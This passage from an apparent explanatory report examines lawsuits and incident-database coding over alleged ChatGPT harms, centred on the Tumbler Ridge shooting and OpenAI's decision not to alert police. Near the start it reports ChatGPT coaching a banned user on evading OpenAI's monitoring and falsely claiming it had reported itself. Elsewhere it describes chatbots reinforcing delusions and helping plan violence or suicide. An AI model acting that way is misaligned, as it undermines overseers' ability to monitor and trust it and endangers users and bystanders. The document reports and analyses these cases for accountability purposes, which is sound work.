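It is hard to say how much difference the advice made. She had already returned to ChatGPT when she got it, and could have worked out something similar herself. The advice may also have been guesswork, since a chatbot doesn't necessarily have information about how its maker monitors users. ChatGPT told Allan Brooks, for example, that it had reported itself to OpenAI, which it had no means of doing. OpenAI did not discover the second account until after the shooting. This could be because the advice worked or because the monitoring would have missed her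 anyway. OpenAI could help settle this by saying whether its systems ever flagged anything on that account.

If the report is accurate, this was a malfunction, because OpenAI cannot have intended its product to coach a banned user. Misalignment in the broad sense is also plausible, if training taught ChatGPT to take the user's side in a complaint, but nobody has published evidence about that. A simpler explanation for ChatGPT helping her escape OpenAI's monitoring is that it was being as agreeable about the ban as it was about the ammunition magazine. That explanation doesn't require misalignment in the narrow sense, in which a model's aims are opposed to its developer's. The case is still misuse, but ChatGPT's reported help weakens any argument that the user alone defeated the safeguards.

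### The warning OpenAI had

The case against the company depends less on Mother Jones, because OpenAI has confirmed the main facts. O'Leary (2026), its vice-president of global policy, wrote in the February letter that human reviewers had considered whether the account broke the usage policy and whether OpenAI should refer it to the police. The Logic reports that OpenAI's stated threshold for a referral was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The company decided that the account broke the policy but did not meet the threshold.

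The reviewers' recommendation is disputed. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and advised telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. The September lawsuits add that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calling it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. Kwon also said that public relations played no part in it. His denials concern who decided and why, and do not contradict the claim that some reviewers wanted to tell the police, which the Wall Street Journal had also reported.

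OpenAI has a good argument that the threat did not meet the threshold for imminence, because the attack took place eight months later, in a different kind of place from the one she had written about. Credibility is harder to judge. According to Mother Jones, she had described attacking a famous shopping mall, with herself as the killer. But she lived in a remote town, and many people write violent fantasies that they never act on. The reviewers had read more of her messages than the public has, so if they did find the threat credible, their view deserves considerable weight.

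But the threshold required a threat to be imminent as well as credible. If the threat she posed was credible but not imminent, OpenAI's rules led only to a ban. OpenAI can't see what a user does after a ban, so having decided that the danger was not yet imminent, it gave up its best chance of noticing if that changed.

OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but it missed the shooter. British Columbia says that OpenAI held her name, email and internet addresses, and approximate location for both accounts. If those details matched, the company could have connected the accounts. Mother Jones cites the Journal's report that company leaders met that summer to examine about 10 cases. With so few, someone could have checked by hand whether each banned user had returned.

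The argument about false alarms is also much less persuasive when only a few users are involved and trained investigators have read their messages.

OpenAI has also defended the decision on privacy grounds. British Columbia replies that the privacy policy in force in June 2025 allowed the company to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. The policy left OpenAI free to choose whether to report, and it is for the courts to decide whether the law required a report.

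Nobody can know whether a report to the police would have prevented the killings. They already had concerns about her, so a report might have persuaded them to act, or they might have filed it with the other reports without acting. In April, Altman wrote, "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". He did not claim that a report would have made no difference.

### OpenAI's figures, and why the message counts differ

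OpenAI and Altman have asked the federal court to dismiss all 41 lawsuits filed by then. Besides their legal arguments, they pointed to how little Van Rootselaar was using ChatGPT before the attack. According to their figures, reported by Infobae, she averaged about 30 messages a day from January to October 2025 but only about three a day from November. They also said that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

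The drop suggests that ChatGPT mattered less to her as the attack approached, which would fit the allegation that she was planning with another person on Discord by then. But at three messages a day, she would still have sent about 300 from November to 10 February, including the December exchange about a gun part and her questions on the final day. The drop is also irrelevant to what OpenAI should have done in June 2025, when she was using ChatGPT heavily.

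The claim about the school is also good evidence, in this case that OpenAI could not have known which building she would attack. But she could discuss school shootings without naming her own school, and according to Mother Jones she did so on the last morning of her life. Also, if ChatGPT had coached her in avoiding attention, what she wrote afterwards would probably contain fewer clues.

British Columbia and the school district give a much larger total of more than 29,000 messages, filling over 4,000 pages. Neither side seems to have explained the gap in public. OpenAI's averages imply about 9,100 messages in the ten months to October, at thirty a day, and 300 after that, for a total of about 9,400. Given the rounding, that is close enough to 10,000 to suggest that OpenAI counted from January 2025. It may also have counted only what she wrote, in which case adding one ChatGPT reply per message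 would give a little over 20,000. Earlier conversations, or a different way of counting retries and uploaded files, might account for the rest.

So the two figures may both be accurate. If OpenAI counted only her messages, its statement about the school says nothing about ChatGPT's replies.

OpenAI's averages seem to cover a single account, but they begin five months before the ban. Either they combine both accounts, or the second account already existed when OpenAI closed the first. According to the lawsuits, she registered a new account after the ban. If the second account existed before the ban, OpenAI could have found it on the day it banned her.

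### The order to unseal the conversations

The figure of 29,000 messages comes from a dispute over whether the account history should stay sealed. OpenAI wanted all of it sealed, while the province and the school district proposed hiding only the sensitive parts. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley largely sided with the province and the district. She allowed redactions of practical guidance on making explosives or other weapons and, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), the removal of one name from the province's complaint.

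OpenAI had argued that disclosure could harm the Canadian police investigation. Corley noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that the province opposed it. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that a US law on stored communications applied to ChatGPT, and she called its reference to British Columbia's privacy law "vague". She wrote that a blanket seal was "particularly inappropriate" because the media had already made many of the conversations known. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes these parts of the ruling. They suggest that what Mother Jones published overlaps with the court's record, which gives its reporting some indirect support, but Corley did not say that each quotation was accurate.

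She also refused to hide possible sexual content involving a minor. In her view, a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". This complaint is separate from the failure to call the police, because even if OpenAI was right about the threshold in June 2025, ChatGPT would still have given violent material to a user who said she was a child in distress.

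The documents are due on the public record on 8 December and were not yet public on 5 December. It is unclear how much will appear. Infobae describes the filing as the complaints with most redactions removed, while CityNews writes that the judge ordered the release of the conversations themselves. The complaints would contain only the passages that the plaintiffs' lawyers chose. The full conversations would let outsiders check whether ChatGPT volunteered its advice about the ban and whether her messages really never mentioned the school.

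Corley is due to hear two more requests on 17 December. OpenAI wants the cases moved to British Columbia, and Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, wants the records opened.

OpenAI is resisting disclosure in Canada too. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked it in February for information about ChatGPT's interactions with Van Rootselaar, and in September ordered it to hand over the documents. OpenAI is challenging that order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). It has been more forthcoming with the police. The RCMP told Global News that every company it had approached for information had complied.

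### What OpenAI changed about telling the police

O'Leary's letter says that OpenAI has loosened its criteria for a referral. The new criteria account for users who may be about to commit violence but have not discussed the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 "if it were discovered today".

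OpenAI thereby concedes that its old threshold was too high for this case, but not that it misapplied that threshold. It is unclear when the threshold changed. In the letter, O'Leary dates the work with experts to "several months ago", which would be before the shooting, but OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect. If the looser criteria were in place before 10 February, a review of earlier bans would have led OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar. Altman promised a review of previously flagged accounts only after the killings, which suggests that the company had not already done one.

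OpenAI also promised the Canadian government a direct point of contact for the police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on the thresholds its automated systems use. Altman offered Canadian experts access to the company's safety office. Bélisle-Pipon (2026), in *OpenAI's Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working*, objects that OpenAI is offering internal changes in place of government oversight. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, criticised OpenAI for not providing a plan to meet its commitments and argued that these should be legal obligations.

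The published rule has changed less than O'Leary's letter suggests. In April OpenAI still wrote that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It had used the same wording when it decided not to report Van Rootselaar, so any change must be in how reviewers apply it. O'Leary promised transparency about referrals, but she did not say in the letter how many users OpenAI reports or how many more it would report under the looser criteria.

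## How do courts divide responsibility between user, model and company?

OpenAI chose to loosen its criteria for telling the police about dangerous users. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs argue that the law already required it to act in June 2025, when it banned Jesse Van Rootselaar. In a civil case, the judge and jury decide whether ChatGPT is a product, whether it was defective, whether OpenAI owed a duty to the people who were hurt, whether OpenAI's failings caused the harm, and whether it has a defence. The plaintiffs can win without proving misalignment, and proof that Van Rootselaar misused ChatGPT would not be enough to clear OpenAI of liability.

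Courts have answered very few of these questions. OpenAI has filed motions to dismiss in Florida and California, but by early December 2026 apparently no judge had ruled on their main arguments. A motion to dismiss asks the judge to end a case before anyone has tested the evidence. When deciding the motion, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so a plaintiff who survives it has not yet proved anything about what the chatbot did.

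### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most important ruling came in May 2025. Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer, had sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in a Florida federal court. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, mainly on First Amendment grounds. According to Futurism, they argued that the amendment's protection of free speech covers chatbot output, including speech that allegedly results in suicide.

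Judge Anne Conway let Garcia's product liability claims go ahead but dismissed a claim for emotional distress. She was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech, according to an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center. But she accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive that output. She also kept Google in the case because it had allegedly helped develop the technology.

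Lawyers disagree about whether the judge found that the chatbot was a product. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) says she did, while *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (Mondaq) says she left the question open. Each is partly right, because her opinion treats the app as a product only where a claim concerns defects in the app, not ideas or expressions within it. Garcia's complaint that the app did not check users' ages concerns a defect in the app. Her complaint about what a character told her son is harder to classify, because a chatbot's design affects users mostly through its words.

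Character.AI agreed to settle *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* in January 2026, apparently before any higher court had reviewed the judge's refusal to dismiss the case. A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal such a refusal immediately, as the free-speech group FIRE notes in the case. No jury decided whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death. Other judges may find the ruling persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

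### What judges decided in 2026

The 2026 rulings are mostly about procedure.

| Date in 2026 | Case | What the judge decided | What is still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Twelve California suits against OpenAI | One judge should handle them together | Every claim in them |
| April | Doe v. OpenAI, about an alleged stalker | His account stays blocked, and OpenAI must hand over his chat logs | Whether OpenAI is liable for what he did |
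| 13 April | The Soelberg estate's suit | It can continue beside the suit over his mother's death | Product, duty and cause |
| September | Florida's suit against OpenAI | It belongs in state court | Whether OpenAI broke Florida law |
| 3 December | The Tumbler Ridge suits | Most of the sealed material should become public | The motions to dismiss |

The February order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), includes Allan Brooks's suit as well as suits over suicides, so one judge will handle both claims by people who recovered and claims over deaths.

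The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg sued OpenAI in federal court over his suicide, after his mother's estate had sued in state court over her killing. Courthouse News reports that the two suits make the same kinds of claim, including defective design and failure to warn. OpenAI asked for the federal suit to be dismissed or paused, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused, partly because the two suits raise different questions of cause. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes him writing that whether ChatGPT caused the mother's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. In principle, a court could hold that the same conversations were a legal cause of one death but not the other.

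In the Doe case, a woman alleges that GPT-4o fed the delusions of her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur, and that he then harassed her (complaint extracted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*, 2026). OpenAI said it first heard of the situation on 8 April, the day before she sued, and suspended his account that day. Her lawyer, Jay Edelson, said the judge had done in less than one business day what OpenAI "refused to do for months", according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The judge's order to keep the account blocked protects her while the case continues, but does not decide who was at fault.

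### Product or service

Under strict liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. A plaintiff who sues for negligence has to prove more, namely that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. The Free Speech Center notes that lawsuits over AI therefore often rely most on product liability.

In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is a dynamic online service rather than a static, tangible product, according to Infobae. It made the same argument in Florida (Field, 2026). The argument has some support in precedent, because courts have typically viewed software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

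Older cases about publishing also help OpenAI. In 1991 the federal appeals court that covers California rejected a product liability claim by two people who became gravely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. But it said aeronautical charts were different, because other courts had treated them as products on the grounds that pilots use them much like an instrument.

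ChatGPT has something in common with both a book and a designed product. An answer about when a student union is busy resembles a passage in a book. Memory that keeps a user's confidences between conversations, or repeated prompts to continue, are easier to describe as part of a product's design. The Raine family's complaint is largely about such features, so it may fare better on this question than the FSU suits, at least where those suits depend on factual answers.

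The *National Law Review* article calls OpenAI's argument potentially "dispositive", meaning it could decide the cases. It could decide the strict liability claims, but the plaintiffs could still sue for negligence even if ChatGPT is a service.

A ruling that ChatGPT is a product would not help every plaintiff either. In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed claims by people who said gambling products had addicted them, because New York law requires a physical injury for product liability. Mondaq discusses this case as a guide for AI companies. A similar rule elsewhere could defeat claims by people like Brooks, who say a chatbot harmed them psychologically, without any judge considering whether the chatbot was badly designed.

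### Defects and foreseeable misuse

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands. This sounds like what AI researchers call malfunction, but there is usually no single faulty copy of ChatGPT to compare with normal ones. The families' lawyers mostly claim that the design was defective or that OpenAI failed to warn users about it.

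California has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, the plaintiff has to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, the plaintiff has to show that the design caused the injury, and the maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury would weigh the benefits and risks of the disputed feature, such as continuing a conversation after a teenager reports a suicide attempt. OpenAI can point out that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT for legitimate purposes, but ChatGPT could keep nearly all its benefits without that feature.

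OpenAI's later safety changes may become evidence too. In strict liability cases, California courts can admit changes made after an injury as evidence of a defect, while federal courts generally exclude them for that purpose. A state jury in the Raine case might hear about the parental controls OpenAI introduced after Adam's death. Plaintiffs in the federal Tumbler Ridge cases probably could not use the looser referral criteria to prove that the old ones were negligent.

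In California, misuse can be a defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Carmakers, for example, have to design for crashes because they know crashes will happen, even though cars are not meant to be crashed. OpenAI is trying to meet this standard when it calls Adam's use "unforeseeable". eWeek's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions* points out that OpenAI would find it harder to call a case like Doe's unforeseeable misuse if a court accepts that chatbots were already known to amplify delusions. The standard will become harder to meet as evidence accumulates, so the defence is weaker for Mathias Habib's death in 2026 than for Adam's in 2025.

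OpenAI's defences in the Raine case also include clauses in its terms of use that limit its liability, according to a summary titled *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Such clauses are weaker against a minor, who can often cancel a contract, and they do not normally bind third parties, such as the people shot at the school in Tumbler Ridge.

### Suicide and crime as superseding causes

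The plaintiffs also have to prove causation. California juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. Conduct usually fails this test if the harm would have happened without it, except when two causes were each enough to produce the harm, as when two fires merge and burn down a house. This exception could matter in the Tumbler Ridge cases if prosecutors are right that James Cody Bryant was also helping the shooter.

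The Soelberg estate claims that the deaths "would not have occurred but for" Soelberg's relationship with ChatGPT. This will be hard to prove if he was already delusional.

Even if a plaintiff proves but-for causation, the defendant may not be liable if a later act superseded that cause. Courts traditionally treated suicide as such an act because the person chose to die. They made exceptions where the defendant's wrongdoing had produced an irresistible impulse, or where a hospital or jail had taken charge of the person. In 1988 the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a professional. OpenAI can argue from this that talking to a suicidal person does not by itself make a company responsible for keeping him alive. The Raines can answer that ChatGPT did more than fail to refer Adam, since they allege that it helped him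 prepare for suicide.

Someone else's intentional crime can also relieve an earlier contributor of liability, but usually not if the earlier conduct was careless because it created the risk of that crime. For example, a hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room cannot escape liability just because the stranger chose to attack the guest.

In the FSU cases, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what Phoenix Ikner planned. The writer Elizabeth Brown similarly argued in Reason magazine that his hundreds of questions did not in themselves indicate a mass shooting, according to The College Fix. That argument is weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because OpenAI staff had read some of Van Rootselaar's messages and considered a referral. OpenAI can still argue that an attack eight months later was too remote from what they read.

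### How a jury would share out the fault

Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility, which is the closest the law comes to what researchers call attribution. California reduces an award by the injured person's share of the fault, however large. If a jury put 40% of the fault on Adam, his parents would lose 40% of their damages. In Florida, since 2023, a person who is more than half to blame for his own injury generally recovers nothing for negligence.

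California and Florida also differ on whether a negligent defendant can reduce its share of the damages by blaming a deliberate attacker. In a 1991 California case, the jury assigned 75% of the fault for an assault in a bar's car park to the attacker and 20% to the bar. For losses such as companionship, a defendant in California pays only its own share. Florida's supreme court, however, held in 1997 that a negligent defendant could not reduce its share by blaming the person who had deliberately shot the plaintiff. So blaming Ikner might save OpenAI much less money in Florida than blaming Van Rootselaar would in California, even if ChatGPT had contributed equally to both attacks.

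OpenAI does not want a California jury or California law to decide the Tumbler Ridge cases. In September it argued that they belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental health care, schools and gun laws. It also said the province's interest in the tragedy "far outweighs" California's interest in regulating companies based there, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. Most of the witnesses and records are in British Columbia, which is a reasonable argument for moving the cases. But OpenAI made the decision not to call the police, and the province itself chose to sue in California.

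### Can a company say that the AI did it?

A jury cannot assign ChatGPT a share of the fault, because a chatbot is not a legal person. A company might still argue that its system acted autonomously, in a way no human chose, so no human should pay damages.

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can no longer defend a lawsuit by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies even to misalignment in the narrow sense, where a model pursues some aim of its own. If such a model hurt someone, its developer could not use the model's independence as a defence against liability.

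AB 316 does not bar most of OpenAI's arguments. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that other people were at fault. OpenAI has blamed Adam Raine and the shooters, and has not argued that ChatGPT acted alone. It is unclear whether AB 316 applies to deaths before 2026, since new laws usually do not apply retroactively. The statute could matter more for AI agents, which can carry out many steps that nobody individually approved.

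### Duties to warn

In product law, a "duty to warn" is a duty to tell users that a product is dangerous. In the shooting cases, it mostly means a duty to tell someone that a particular user is dangerous, and people generally have no such legal duty.

Psychotherapists are an exception. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists who know, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Mark Stacey, whose wife died in Tumbler Ridge, relied on this duty in a filing on 29 October, according to Infobae.

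OpenAI replied on 18 November that it should not be held to this standard (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). According to Infobae, OpenAI argued that the company, Altman and ChatGPT are not licensed psychotherapists under California law.

That is literally true, so Stacey must persuade the court to extend the rule. He has a reasonable argument by analogy, because OpenAI's reviewers, like a therapist, learned of a possible danger through private conversations and could act. But a therapist has met the patient and is trained to judge such threats, while OpenAI has to sort through the messages of hundreds of millions of strangers. Even if the court accepts the analogy, it may not help him, because California now limits a therapist's liability largely to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims, and OpenAI says none of Van Rootselaar's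 messages mentioned the school.

The plaintiffs can also argue that OpenAI increased the danger. Someone who does that usually owes ordinary care to the people threatened, even without a special relationship. OpenAI would have increased the danger if ChatGPT helped Van Rootselaar plan or kept her fixated on violence. On this theory, the chatbot's answers matter as much as OpenAI's failure to call the police.

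Giansante writes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* that no clear legal framework in Canada requires AI companies to report dangerous users. She contrasts them with banks, which must flag transactions linked to money laundering or terrorism. British Columbia has called for changes to the Criminal Code, which only the federal parliament can amend. If parliament made it a crime not to report a credible threat, prosecutors might not have to prove that a report would have prevented an attack. The families suing for negligence over the missing report have to prove something close to that, and it may be the hardest part of their case.

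### Free speech

OpenAI has raised the First Amendment in both the FSU and Tumbler Ridge cases. Vandana Joshi, whose husband died at FSU, told the court in October that the amendment could not shield the company's conduct (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

Free-speech advocates think Conway was too quick to set aside the question of whether chatbot output is protected speech in the Garcia case. FIRE calls her treatment of it "cursory" and supports the company's argument that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises the ruling. The critics' concern about the consequences is reasonable, because if words lose protection when software arranges them, a government could restrict a chatbot's answers about abortion or elections as easily as its answers about guns.

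But speech that is generally protected can still lead to liability. The law professor John Banzhaf told The College Fix that the defence would probably fail for OpenAI, as it had for the publishers of a book that someone used as a guide to murder. He apparently meant *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, a 1997 appeals court decision about a manual for contract killers. That precedent is weaker than it sounds, because the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help murderers. OpenAI has made no such concession, and a general-purpose chatbot is very different from a murder manual.

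The defence is strongest where ChatGPT gave a true answer to a factual question. It is much less relevant to claims that the company failed to check a child's age or let a banned user open a second account.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, protects online services from liability as publishers of content that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on a social network, the victim can sue the user but usually not the network. OpenAI raised this immunity as one of its defences in the Raine case, according to the summary of its filing.

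The immunity doesn't clearly apply to ChatGPT, because ChatGPT writes its own replies. OpenAI could argue that a model only rearranges text from other people and the user's prompts, but the immunity does not cover a company that helped to create the content, even in part. According to Mondaq, courts in recent social media cases have allowed claims about a platform's design or its failure to warn, while barring claims about what users posted. The National Law Review article calls the defence "highly unlikely" to succeed for AI companies. Apparently, no court has decided the point in any of the cases described here.

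### When prosecutors drop the case but the lawsuit continues

James Gates alleges that his wife consulted ChatGPT during their marital problems and that it drew up a plan to poison him. He went to the police, and in 2025 prosecutors in Charlotte, North Carolina, charged her with attempted murder and food contamination. They dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence. Gates has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, according to Hindustan Times, which reports no response from the company.

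The alleged would-be killer faces no charges, yet the maker of the tool she allegedly used faces a lawsuit. This is possible partly because prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil plaintiff only has to show that his account is more likely true than not. Dropping the charges also did not establish that nothing had happened, and it does not bind the civil court.

Gates still faces much of the same problem. To hold OpenAI responsible for a poisoning, he would have to prove that he was harmed and that ChatGPT's answers contributed to the harm. If his wife asked questions but did nothing with the answers, he may have little to claim for, even if the answers were bad. OpenAI can cite the prosecutors' doubts to argue that there was no misuse for ChatGPT to assist.

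In the FSU case, a jury could convict Ikner of murder and a civil court could still find OpenAI either liable or not liable, because a crime by the user does not settle the company's civil liability. Criminal charges against OpenAI would be even harder to prove than civil claims, because Florida would have to meet a stricter standard of proof and would probably have to show that the company or its employees had a guilty state of mind.

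### The eight states

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own state courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

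These are mainly consumer-protection suits, which avoid many of the difficulties the families face. The central allegation is that OpenAI misled the public by promoting ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing the risks. A state can often prove this deception without showing that ChatGPT caused a particular death. It also hardly matters whether a dead teenager broke the terms of use, because the claim is about what OpenAI told its customers.

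According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, the states want civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims, and some want OpenAI to delete data it allegedly collected unlawfully from minors. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants policies for the whole industry rather than for one company. In August, it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls.

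The states will still have to identify specific statements that were misleading. "Safe" may be too vague to qualify, and OpenAI has published some of its product's limits. Both sides can cite its August 2025 admission that safeguards can degrade in long conversations, OpenAI as evidence that it disclosed the risk and the states as evidence that it knew of the risk when it later promoted ChatGPT.

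Because each state sued separately, eight courts could reach different conclusions about similar conduct. If OpenAI settles, the states could also obtain money and changes to ChatGPT without a court deciding whether it had hurt anyone. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety.

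## How do incident databases and reporting laws file these cases?

Incident databases record a cause much sooner than courts do, sometimes within days of the first news story, and different databases sometimes list different causes for the same case. Governments have begun to require AI companies to report some incidents, but the American definitions of a reportable incident would probably exclude most of the cases described so far.

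### Three databases, two collections

The AI Incident Database is a public archive in which editors group news stories and company statements into numbered incidents. They name the alleged developer of each AI system, its "deployer" and the people it harmed. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers news articles automatically, and software writes the summaries and explains why each event counts as an incident. The monitor has fields for details such as the type of harm and the AI's task, but none for intent or main cause, so any judgement about those appears only in the machine-written explanations.

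The third database, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database. According to MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, it adds severity ratings for ten categories of harm. It also classifies incidents using a scheme that researchers originally built to sort risks described in publications. The AI Incident Database displays codes from the same scheme with its own entries, so matching codes in the two databases are not independent confirmation.

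The causal part of the MIT scheme has three fields, which the AI Incident Database defines as follows.

- Entity is whoever or whatever is "presented as the main cause". The code is "AI" if the risk comes from the system's own decisions or actions, such as generating harmful content. It is "human" if the risk comes from what people do, including improper use and a poor choice of training data. "Other" covers ambiguous cases.
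- Intent is whether the outcome was expected or unexpected "from pursuing a goal".
- Timing is whether the risk arose before or after deployment.

A separate set of codes places each incident in one of 23 subdomains, such as fraud or overreliance.

The definition of intent does not specify whose goal counts. In one set of 988 classified incidents, 416 had the code "intentional", but only 281 had the code "human" and eight "other", so at least 127 must combine "AI" with "intentional". That combination does not show that the AI systems wanted to hurt someone, since the definition's own example of an intentional risk is an AI that people have programmed to deceive.

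### The codes for the five cases

OECD has several entries for some cases, and the table uses the one with the most complete fields.

| Case | MIT entity, intent and timing | MIT subdomain | Deployer, according to the AI Incident Database | OECD: task of the AI | OECD: severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Human, intentional, post-deployment | 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence | The hacking group | Content generation | AI incident |
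| Raine | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | OpenAI, GPT-4o and ChatGPT | Chatbot, content generation | AI incident |
| Soelberg | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | Soelberg | Chatbot, content generation | AI incident |
| Florida State University | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Phoenix Ikner and OpenAI | Chatbot, content generation | Blank |
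| Tumbler Ridge | Human, other, post-deployment | 6.5 Governance failure | OpenAI and ChatGPT | Event/anomaly detection | Blank |

The two school shootings share almost no codes in the table, although both attackers reportedly consulted ChatGPT about violence and weapons. The editors of the AI Incident Database say in *Incident 1375* that they included Tumbler Ridge because of how OpenAI flagged the account and decided whether to escalate it. That was what the news covered in February 2026, months before Mother Jones published its detailed reports on ChatGPT's advice. The codes therefore describe the company's failure to call the police and leave out what the chatbot told the attacker.

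The OECD's entry, *OpenAI Detected Violent Intent in ChatGPT User Before Canadian Mass Shooting* (2026), lists a task that fits OpenAI's monitoring system rather than the chatbot. It lists death as the only type of harm, although the attack also wounded people.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1263* puts the espionage campaign under the MIT subdomain for disinformation, surveillance and influence, so anyone who searches the MIT codes for cyberattacks will miss the best-known AI cyberattack. Spying is a kind of surveillance, but the subdomain's definition also mentions an aim of manipulating politics, opinion or behaviour, which nobody has alleged here. MITRE, which maintains a catalogue of hacking techniques, files the campaign under the attackers and describes how they manipulated Claude Code.

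The deaths of Adam Raine and Stein-Erik Soelberg have identical MIT codes, which attribute the harm to the chatbot ("AI") but also describe what the user did ("overreliance and unsafe use"). The AI Incident Database lists the two users differently. *Incident 1204* lists Soelberg as both the deployer of ChatGPT and one of the people it harmed. *Incident 1192* (2025) lists Adam only as a victim, and its deployers are OpenAI and, strangely, the chatbot itself. Both users had an ordinary consumer product, so the difference may be due to Soelberg having killed someone else.

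### Coding the Florida State University case twice

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1487* (2026) codes the Florida State University (FSU) shooting as "AI, unintentional, post-deployment". A coder can reach this code by starting from the lawsuits over ChatGPT's answers. The entity is "AI" because generating harmful content counts as an action of the AI. The intent is "unintentional" because the deaths were not an expected result of ChatGPT answering questions. The timing is "post-deployment" because people were already using the product.

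A coder who starts from the criminal charges gets a different entity and intent but the same timing. Ikner is accused of using ChatGPT to prepare a killing, which is improper use by a person, so the entity is "human". The deaths were the expected outcome of his alleged goal, so the intent is "intentional".

Both sets of codes fit the definitions, because the scheme records who is *presented as* the main cause, and prosecutors and plaintiffs present different ones. A researcher counting incidents that a person caused intentionally will include the shooting only if it has the second set of codes, but one counting misuse by subdomain will include it either way, because 4.2 belongs to the category "Malicious Actors & Misuse".

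A third classification is possible. Vandana Joshi, the widow suing OpenAI, alleges as one alternative that the company never designed ChatGPT to recognise such a threat. That would be an unintentional human failure before deployment.

Coders could also classify the GTG-1002 case differently. Anthropic estimates that Claude did most of the tactical work, so a coder who defines the main cause as whatever carried out most of the steps would choose "AI". A coder who looks for the person behind the final harmful act would choose "human" for all five cases, including the suicides.

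*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an aviation classification system that records causes at four levels, so investigators don't have to choose a single cause. The levels include the organisation and its supervisors as well as the person who made the final error. A similar record of the FSU shooting could list Ikner's alleged plan, ChatGPT's answers and OpenAI's monitoring separately.

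### Would two coders agree?

Apparently nobody has published a figure for how often two people would agree on an incident's entity, intent and timing. In the AI Incident Database, a program assigned the MIT codes using a method Simon Mylius developed. The database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes plans for a further study of the program's quality and asks readers to treat trends as "illustrative" until then.

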